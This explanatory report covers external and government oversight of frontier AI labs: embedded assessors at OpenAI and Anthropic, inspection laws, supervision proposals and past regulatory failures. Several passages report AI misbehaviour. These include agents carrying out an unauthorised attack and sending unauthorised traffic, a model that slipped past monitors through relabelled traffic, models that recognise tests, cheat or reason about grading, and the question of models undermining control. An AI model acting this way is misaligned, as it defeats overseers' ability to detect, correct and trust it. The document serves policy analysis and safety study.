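Apollo has the most detailed agreement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the means by which people keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. OpenAI has set out four claims for Apollo to test:

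- Training did not give models an incentive to undermine control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- People could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Ordinary tests of finished models can't settle the claim about internal use because of evaluation awareness. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and read the models' reasoning and rewards from training runs. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unflattering.

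METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey, and thezvi points out that METR had asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

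Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's alignment tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI runs these tests after a model's main training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, working with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

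Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. thezvi remarks that this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that its client recently considered buying is an awkward choice of assessor. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public much reason to believe OpenAI's claims about them.

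### What employees may tell the assessors

Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

Another rule covers what Apollo can publish from these conversations. If an approved engineer mentions that one of the monitors did not work for a week, Apollo can't report this on the engineer's word alone. It needs either an attestation from OpenAI (a formal statement that the information is correct) or independent proof, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

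The rule has a sensible purpose. Employees misremember things or repeat rumours about systems they don't work on, and a false claim in a published assessment could do real damage. An attestation also commits the company to a statement that others may later prove untrue, which is why FirstEnergy's written replies to the NRC in 2001 became important evidence.

But an attestation is the company's own word, so it isn't independent verification. The rule also weakens an embedded evaluator's best source, employees, who can reveal things the company would leave out of its documents. To get an employee's remark attested, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and if only a few approved people knew the fact, OpenAI could probably guess who mentioned it. Unless Apollo can find the evidence elsewhere and leave the conversation out, an engineer who reports something embarrassing has little protection,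 and after October's dismissals few are likely to take that risk.

### Redactions, conflicts and disputes

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. This is a clear improvement on the monitoring exercise, whose researchers could not mention redactions.

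Transluce has a similar right, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the monitoring exercise and the Hugging Face attack both concerned what agents do inside the company before the public sees them. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but badly on the internal one, it can publish only the finding about released models.

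Transluce can, however, go above the company's managers and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and it may also approach the committee directly. This arrangement is unusually good for an embedded overseer. Segarra had no comparable route to the Federal Reserve committee that overruled her. Judging by the published terms, the Safety and Security Committee can't order OpenAI to let Transluce publish more than the agreement allows, but its members will know what the public report leaves out.

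OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who come on site, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for all the assessments. For bank examiners, cooling-off periods guard against leniency, but AI companies also worry about their secrets reaching a competitor. A rule written to protect secrets might bar an assessor from joining OpenAI's rivals but not from joining OpenAI, so the assessor could still be lenient in the hope of a job there.

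### Too narrow, or a first step

Critics mainly complain that these terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Such messages are useful to assessors because staff write them for one another, not for an inspector. The internal production reports at Upper Big Branch were useful to investigators for the same reason.

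Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly drop. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, assessors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Both men have reason to resent the company, but the assessors' own descriptions of their terms support both accounts.

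As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the more important gap. They cover how models behave and how good certain tests and monitors are. An assessor could get all of that right without noticing that managers had ignored a rule about when to stop a training run. The SEC's Washington examiners had the same problem when they planned their work on Madoff around front-running.

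Six people may learn more in four months if they have a narrow, defined claim and the data to test it than if they can read everything. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called METR's task extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were reasonable if broader ones followed. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse unreasonably.

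OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learned. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said it was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

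The point about standards is only partly right. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Anthropic's terms had been public for a month, and although one company's terms are not a standard, they show that a developer can offer more. The lack of a standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI gave less than its chief executive had promised. OpenAI instead linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it and other companies signed in September. That accord asks for independent assessments of safety controls, which is a much easier promise to keep than the chief executive's.

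### The two companies' terms

The table compares METR's embedded team at Anthropic with the four assessments at OpenAI. Where the terms are clear for only one assessor, the table names that assessor.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Agreed questions, models and periods |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as to a colleague | Apollo: approved employees only; OpenAI must attest to what they say, or Apollo must prove it |
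| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the scope; Apollo: also material withheld for feasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories set beforehand; METR can object in public | Apollo and Transluce reach their own conclusions; OpenAI can redact confidential information; they can explain the effect |
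| Unreleased models | No general ban on publishing | Transluce: nothing about internal-only models |
| Company's own safety commitments | Amodei said outside evaluators would verify them | Not covered |

Apollo's terms are closest to the middle of Anthropic's three tiers. The gap is widest for METR, which will examine only a single training run at OpenAI. That difference may reflect caution as much as a wish to hide things, since OpenAI's agents had recently caused a serious incident and the company was accusing former employees of mishandling information. But those events are also why outsiders want a closer look.

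Anthropic's terms are better on paper, but the company heavily redacted METR's November study of its research speed, so those terms don't guarantee a more informative report. Apollo could in principle publish more about a narrow claim than METR can about a broad one.

### Results and California's lawsuit

The November agreements will produce little before 2027. Transluce's six-week assessment lasts until about mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with about eight more weeks early in 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. That second assessment would come closer to checking how OpenAI makes decisions, but the two have not settled the details. Apollo did not give a starting date for its four-month assessment.

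California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state has yet to prove these allegations. If the case reaches discovery, the state will be able to ask about incidents that OpenAI left out of METR's assessment, and a judge will settle disputes over what OpenAI must hand over.

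## Legal powers to inspect AI companies and proposals for resident inspectors

By December 2026 no government had posted a resident safety inspector inside an AI company. China comes nearest. The policy writer Leicht points out in *Send Them In* that the Communist Party involves itself in companies across most Chinese industries, but party officials are there for political reasons and do not inspect models. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies agreed to it.

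American and British law gives officials no general right to enter a developer's offices and watch the work. Police with a warrant can search an AI company as they can any other, and the Federal Trade Commission can demand records from a company it suspects of deceiving consumers, but both powers are for investigating suspected offences. The measures written for advanced AI offer the following:

| Measure | May officials enter? | May they compel records and interviews? | May they stop a model? | Who chooses and pays the checker? |
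|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | No | Records and access to the model; no power to interview staff | Yes, on the EU market | The Commission, which can appoint outside experts |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No | Companies must publish safety plans and report incidents | No | Illinois requires an independent auditor from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | No, private verifiers assess the company | Incident reports and yearly audits | In an emergency | The company hires a verifier that the government has licensed |
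| White House Accord | No | No | No | The company |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No | The government, which tests what the company provides |

### Europe: strong powers, exercised from outside

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these don't settle whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, and its access can include the source code. Article 93 lets it tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,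 whichever is higher.

None of the three articles lets officials enter a company's premises, although the Commission's competition inspectors can do so unannounced. Article 75 may allow entry. It gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and in EU product law those powers include on-site inspections. But they are meant for checking products and probably would not support a permanent presence in a research laboratory.

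The Act also mainly covers models that developers have put on the European market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's own tests. By December the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and the procedure starts with requests for documents, so there are few examples of enforcement to judge it by. The Act recommends that large developers use outside checkers but does not require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

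### State laws and private verifiers

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on the safety plans of frontier AI developers. The laws rely mostly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their plans and report serious incidents. It creates an office for this work in the Department of Financial Services, which has long examined banks, but does not let the department block a model's release.

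Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring an annual independent audit from 2028. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required outside evaluation, which was true only of requirements already in force. Laws that require an audit usually leave the company to hire the auditor, as Gujarat's court order did. SB 315 will be open to the same weakness unless the state controls the choice of auditor or re-checks the results.

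Leicht noted in September that California had also just joined the few states using independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government approves to judge developers' safety measures. California's SB 813 takes this approach, while AB 1405 concerns a state register of AI auditors. A register identifies qualified auditors, but each company still chooses its own.

### The FRONTIER Act

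The main bill in Congress would apply the same idea nationally. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Its duties increase with the size of the developer. The newsletter writer amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, who is critical of the bill, describes two of the levels:

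- Large developers would publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, the security of their models and decisions about release. An independent auditor would check each year that they followed it.
- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment.

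The verifier would have a harder task than the auditor. It would have to judge whether the framework, even if the company followed it perfectly, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses a model only internally. None of OpenAI's embedded assessments covers this.

The company would hire the verifier, but the Commerce Department would license it, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the market had enough independent verifiers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model, stresses that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. A similar threat did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. Licensing would be more effective if someone regularly repeated part of each verifier's work to check it.

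The government itself could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe were imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. His plan would put officials in charge of a test before release, which is different from posting them inside the company.

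The bill's prospects are poor in the short term. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republicans then lost the House in the midterm elections, and Keith expects the Democrat Frank Pallone to take over the responsible committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). If the bill has not passed when the old Congress ends, it must start again. It has a Democratic co-sponsor, which should help, but it would also override the three states' safety laws.

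### A voluntary accord and an informal veto

On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their models can do and, as quoted by NPR, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Signing was voluntary, and the document seems to have no legal force. A company could hire a lenient auditor without clearly breaking its promise.

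Five days later President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. Its other members are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon's research chief. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, Trump said he formed the group following the accord, but nothing the government has released gives it a role in enforcing the pledge. Clayton has pointed to finance as a precedent for developing standards, since the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. He has not proposed putting examiners inside AI companies.

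In November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force will coordinate prosecutions and litigation, with an emphasis on foreign agents and criminals who misuse AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

The administration has more influence than these documents suggest. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." According to Leicht, the White House indicates what it wants, and the companies comply because they are too cautious to find out what would happen if they refused. He doubts that the practice is fully constitutional but expects nobody to sue, since OpenAI and Anthropic would risk their plans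 to go public.

The White House blocks model releases with nobody on site and doubtful authority, whereas the NRC had both inspectors and authority at Davis-Besse but let the reactor run. The White House may be blocking the wrong releases, because most of what it knows about an unreleased model comes from the developer.

### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* lists both as partners. Neither can require a developer to hand over a model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that companies give access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. It concludes that a body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what companies let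 it see.

A company may give evaluators little time when nothing obliges it to give more. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, cut back its plans to fit, and received four. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Government testers have some advantages, including classified intelligence about weapons, which OpenAI's blueprint says no private company can match. But they can use that intelligence only on the models and for the time that a company allows.

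### Proposals modelled on bank examiners

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills 2025) makes the most developed case for permanently assigning officials to oversee particular AI companies. It defines supervision as a regime in which officials can gather information from a company and have wide discretion over how to use it. Supervisors could "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" the release of a model. Shorter summaries of the case emphasize milder measures. In GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, supervisors begin with informal guidance and escalate only if necessary, and companies have a reason to be open because they receive gentler treatment if they are.

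*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, builds on Wills by estimating how many supervisors would be needed. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Only three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI, so the same staffing would require 45 to 120 supervisors. METR has six people at Anthropic, fewer than half as many as the smallest of these bank teams.

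The essay argues that nuclear power and finance have this kind of oversight because accidents are very damaging, the firms are few and hard to understand from outside, and things can go wrong quickly between scheduled inspections. It argues that all of this holds for AI. Like METR, it also argues that a check tied to each release would come too late.

The essay treats bank examiners as a better model for overseeing AI companies than the NRC's resident inspectors. Nuclear inspectors have to be on site because they check physical equipment such as valves and pipes. In finance nearly everything can be checked remotely, and British regulators tend not to station staff permanently at banks. The essay expects AI to be similar, with supervisors reading logs, models' written reasoning and internal documents remotely, attending meetings and questioning staff. They would work at the company's offices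 mainly when they needed to study a model's internal workings.

Basing supervisors off site would reduce the daily contact that can lead to cultural capture, but supervisors would also learn less. An engineer is less likely to mention a worry on a video call scheduled a week earlier than to an official in the same office. Giving supervisors an office on site but having them spend regular periods away from it, roughly what the New York Fed moved towards after Segarra's dismissal, seems better than either extreme.

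The essay should also be more doubtful about copying the way bank supervisors focus on risk management. The Federal Reserve mainly assesses whether a bank manages its risks well, and looks at the risks themselves only on important questions or when it suspects something. The essay proposes starting the same way at AI companies. This is sensible for a small team, but it is open to Michelle Bowman's objection that supervisors who concentrate on process neglect more obvious dangers.

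The essay covers security only briefly. It proposes that officials do the most sensitive work at the company so that the regulator does not hold copies of models. It does not discuss what security clearances supervisors would need, although some would have to combine a company's secrets with classified government knowledge of weapons.

### Proposals that keep officials at a distance

Leicht also wants permanent overseers inside the companies, but thinks they should not be officials. A few people from an organisation such as METR or Apollo would read the company's Slack messages, sit in its cafeteria, search its logs, ask to interview executives and have a direct line to the government. They would also investigate incidents at the government's request. They could not give orders, and officials would decide separately on any action.

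He gives four reasons for using outsiders. The government lacks the expertise. No one knows which department will end up in charge of AI, so skills built up in one might be wasted if another takes over. Evaluators already know the companies' staff, whereas if officials joined a Slack channel, "the channel would go quiet." He also considers permanent officials inside private companies too intrusive. His plan can start without a new law, as long as the White House tells the companies what it expects. Later the government could sign formal agreements with evaluators, or turn some into federally funded research centres, which can handle national security work more easily.

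ARI's blueprint gives the government a larger role. Officials would hold each developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards and examine developers directly. They would also accredit outside verifiers and assign them to companies. Assignment is the important part because it prevents companies from choosing their own verifiers, which both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's terms allow.

AI developers have also published plans. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's plan was most specific about overriding state laws and largely left the government to create the measurement methods, risk thresholds and assessment institutions. Anthropic published a proposal eight days later to test models much as the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Anthropic's plan is more demanding, but Boeing's pilots showed how much the aviation regulator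 depends on what a manufacturer chooses to tell it.

Other proposals rely less on the state. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a private profession of commercial and nonprofit auditors, partly so that safety would not depend entirely on the government's technical capacity. RAND has set out several models for securing frontier AI. In one, developers need government authorisation to sell to federal agencies, and in another, an industry consortium certifies firms. Either could give companies a reason to accept checks without giving anyone a legal right to enter their premises.

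### Trade secrets

The first objection to resident officials is that each person with access could leak information or be targeted by foreign spies. Wills accepts that supervision creates this risk. Keeping models on the company's premises deals with the theft of the model itself, but officials still leave with what they have learned. After the leak from the New York Fed to Goldman, AI companies would have good reason to fear such leaks.

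The essay on continuous supervision treats the danger as limited because it assumes supervisors would seldom need to see training algorithms, which are among the most valuable secrets. That assumption was plausible when the main question was whether a finished model was dangerous, but it is less so now that regulators also want to know how fast AI is speeding up AI research. METR, for example, needed figures on training and computing power for its November study of Anthropic. An official bound by secrecy could at least have passed the unredacted version to someone with authority to act.

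### Finding the people

Most people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, which Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* cites as an argument against federal review. Leicht thinks CAISI has talented staff but weak political support. There are also few private evaluators. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told NPR that the whole field consisted of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

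Fees on AI companies could pay for supervisors, as fees on banks usually pay for bank supervision. If each of 120 supervisors cost $1 million a year, far more than officials earn, the total would be $120 million. A single company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would be spending an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the fee would be easy to collect. But Congress would have to exempt the posts from ordinary government pay rules, and many candidates would still own shares in a company they were meant to supervise or have friends there.

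The science of AI safety is also immature. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of core damage, though sometimes badly, whereas there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. The essay uses the lack of a measure to argue for giving supervisors discretion, because nobody could write precise rules, but it is an equally good reason to worry about how they would use that discretion.

### Delay

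AI companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* therefore objects that each week of government delay shortens the only period when a model earns well. The 20 business days that AEF-1 recommends would take up about a third of a three-month window.

This objection is strong against a review that begins when the model is finished but weaker against resident inspectors, who could do much of the testing while the company was still training the model and using it internally. A developer might prefer inspectors who already knew its systems to a blocked release with no stated reason. Private verification could have the same problem, since amuse fears that too few verifiers will qualify and that developers will have to queue for them.

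### Political misuse

GovAI concedes in its summary of Wills's case that discretion can produce arbitrary or biased decisions. Officials who can read a company's messages and delay its products could punish it for its politics or favour a competitor. The White House already stops releases without stating its criteria, and inspectors would give it more information, which it could use well or badly. Leicht's outside evaluators are meant to stand between the government and the company, but they would provide little separation if they owed their position to the same White House and took calls from it.

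Commentators also disagree about what inspectors should look for. Wills warns that a supervisor set up to prevent catastrophes may be given privacy and discrimination duties as well and lose its focus. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the public would not trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Both concerns deserve consideration because an inspectorate needs public confidence as well as technical merit.

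Political pressure can also make a regulator too weak, as happened in 2026 to the NRC, the agency that most advocates of resident inspectors cite. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that the NRC, reorganising itself to carry out Trump's executive orders, proposed to cut its annual inspection hours by 40 per cent. Former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane compared the danger to that in Japan before the Fukushima accident, when the government and the plant's owner were too close. Officials said the resident inspectors would stay, but they would have far fewer visiting specialists to call on.

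## How resident government inspectors in AI companies could fail

The table shows how each of the five stages of oversight fared in the five industrial cases. "Held" means the stage was not the problem. "Not reached" means an earlier failure left officials with nothing to act on.

| Case | Access | Observation | Interpretation | Escalation | Action | Capture, evasion or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
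| Davis-Besse (residents) | Held | Partly failed | Failed | Partly failed | Failed | Mostly neither; possible capture in the decision to wait |
| Madoff (visitors) | Held | Failed | Failed | Partly failed | Not reached | Evasion, which inexperience made easy |
| Upper Big Branch (visitors) | Partly failed | Failed | Held | Partly failed | Failed | Evasion, plus hazards that nobody hid |
| MMS and Macondo (visitors) | Held | Partly failed | Failed | Partly failed | Not reached | Neither at the well; signs of capture at the Lake Charles office |
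| Goldman Sachs (embedded) | Held | Held | Held, though disputed | Failed | Failed | Possible cultural capture, unproven |

Each regulator had most of the important evidence or could have demanded it, although MMS had no rule requiring BP to hand over its cement tests. In every case except the mine, the regulator's staff also took the firm's word on a doubtful point, such as the source of a leak or the meaning of a contract clause.

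Investigators documented deliberate deception in two cases, Madoff and Massey, and both regulators relied on visiting inspectors. Nobody has shown that capture caused any of the five failures, at least by Carpenter and Moss's standard. At Davis-Besse and Goldman, where the overseers were embedded, the final failure was that officials inside the regulator had a finding or a strong suspicion and did not act on it. Visiting inspectors more often missed the danger, as one would expect if time on site brings knowledge. This suggests that resident AI inspectors may have more trouble getting their own superiors to act than getting access to information. But the pattern rests on two cases, and Goldman counts as a failure only if Carmen Segarra was right.

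### Predictions from the older cases

Suppose a government posts a permanent team at a frontier AI developer. The cases suggest six ways in which it could fail.

| Failure | Case behind it | Sign that it is happening | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors see the evidence but cannot read it | Davis-Besse, Macondo | Reports repeat the company's explanations and describe no test of them | Specialists on call; a duty to test explanations of anything odd |
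| They work from documents the company selects | Madoff | Inspectors never find a document that the company had not offered | Direct searches, random draws, records from outside the company |
| They soften findings to keep access | New York Fed | Findings weaken between the first draft and the final report | A legal right of access; off-site colleagues who compare drafts |
| They hope for a job at the company | MMS | Inspectors record fewer findings in their last months, then join the company | Cooling-off periods; re-checks of their last months' work |
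| Their superiors prefer delay | Davis-Besse, New York Fed | Findings stay open for months without a written decision | Deadlines, written reasons, a separate channel for dissent |
| They cannot stop a training run | Upper Big Branch | The next run starts before the company has answered the last finding | A short list of actions that inspectors may halt |

The most likely failure is probably that inspectors misread what they see, because developers misread their own systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only after an audit in July. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model known as "Hacker-Opus", although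 the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The knowledge that the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse lacked already existed, but some of what AI inspectors would need to know does not exist yet, so training them will help less than making them test what the company tells them.

The records an inspector sees can be incomplete even when nobody intends to deceive. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in the spring of 2026, it found that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitors no longer covered it. An inspector who read every monitored record would have missed that traffic, and so would Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues also warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to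 channels that evaluators can't see. The SEC could have caught Madoff by asking the depository for its records. For an AI inspector, the nearest equivalent to the depository may be the data centre's operator, who knows how much computing power a customer used, but this doesn't help if the developer owns the data centre.

A legal right of access would weaken the motive for softening findings but not remove it. Goldman had to answer the New York Fed's questions, yet an examiner still worried that the firm would stop volunteering information. METR has acknowledged a similar pressure from its need for good relations with the companies. Government inspectors would not need a company's permission to be there, but they would still need engineers willing to talk. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work at the company should periodically review the evaluators' findings.

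The evidence that job prospects make inspectors lenient is mixed, but a cooling-off period is a modest precaution worth taking if it bars inspectors from joining the company they inspected or its competitors. The ban would keep them out of most of the few frontier AI companies, so the government might have to pay them while they wait.

Delay could do more harm in AI than it did in banking. The San Francisco Fed spent more than seven months on a memorandum to Silicon Valley Bank, and a developer could train and release a model in that time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a concern go to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The inspector's own superiors would need time limits too.

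MSHA cited the Upper Big Branch mine 49 times under its rules on combustible material and rock dust, but the dust remained. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervision works partly because a supervisor can eventually act, for example by blocking a dividend, while an embedded evaluator can only report. They would let an outside supervisor halt training runs above a stated amount of computing power, the release of models above a stated capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment).

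Inspectors may fail to use the powers they have. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant but never issued it. Officials might find it easier to stop a training run than a bank or a reactor, since a developer can usually save the model and resume later, though its idle computers would still cost money.

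### Rooms that inspectors may not enter

Inspectors kept their access in four of the five cases, but they may not in AI, because companies have some good reasons to keep them out. An intruder with an evaluator's credentials might steal a model, remove its safety controls or insert a hidden flaw, according to research that Charnock and colleagues cite. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) treat security as a central problem for any outside evaluation that goes beyond questioning a finished model. Having inspectors work on site reduces the danger.

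Inspectors in other fields already accept limits on their access. International nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" within the sites a country has declared, and the country may have someone accompany them. In American facilities that hold the most sensitive intelligence, cleared staff must escort anyone without clearance at all times. An AI developer that works for the military could have projects that are off limits to its safety inspectors, who would have no way to judge whether the restriction was justified.

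One warning sign would be a rising share of the company's computing power going to closed projects. The government could clear at least some of the inspectors for every project. For the other inspectors, Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a useful rule that classification may hide a record's contents but never its existence, so that inspectors at least know how much they are missing.

Inspectors also need to keep some information from the company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep some test questions from the developer, or the results mean little. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers log what evaluators do and check it against the agreed scope. This is reasonable security, but the company can also learn what an inspector is looking for from a log of every file the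 inspector opens. At the Upper Big Branch mine, a guard at the gate gave the operator this kind of warning.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This evaluation awareness can mislead both the inspector and the company even when both are honest, so it is neither capture nor evasion by the firm.

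Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested by asking it whether a transcript comes from a test, or by looking for signs of awareness in its internal activity. Developers usually have another AI model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). That method misses any awareness the model does not write down.

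Rates of evaluation awareness rose in 2025. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported a rate of 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. Charnock and colleagues cite a rise from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during the training of OpenAI's o3, which may be the same result.

For 2026 the most detailed figures concern Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, summarises. Internal activity suggested that the model considered it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The breakdown by turn (one step of a conversation) was:

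| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written remarks only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model showed clear internal signs in 6.8 per cent of turns, but also wrote about what they indicated in only 0.3 per cent of turns. An inspector who read only the text would have noticed about one in 23 of the turns with these signs.

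Later models show no improvement. In June 2026 Anthropic described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Sonnet 5 wrote significantly more often than earlier models about being tested. According to Transformer, GPT-6 Astra did this much more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When an OpenAI test offered both models a tempting way to cheat, Sol took it most of the time and Astra never did. But Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs, according to *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

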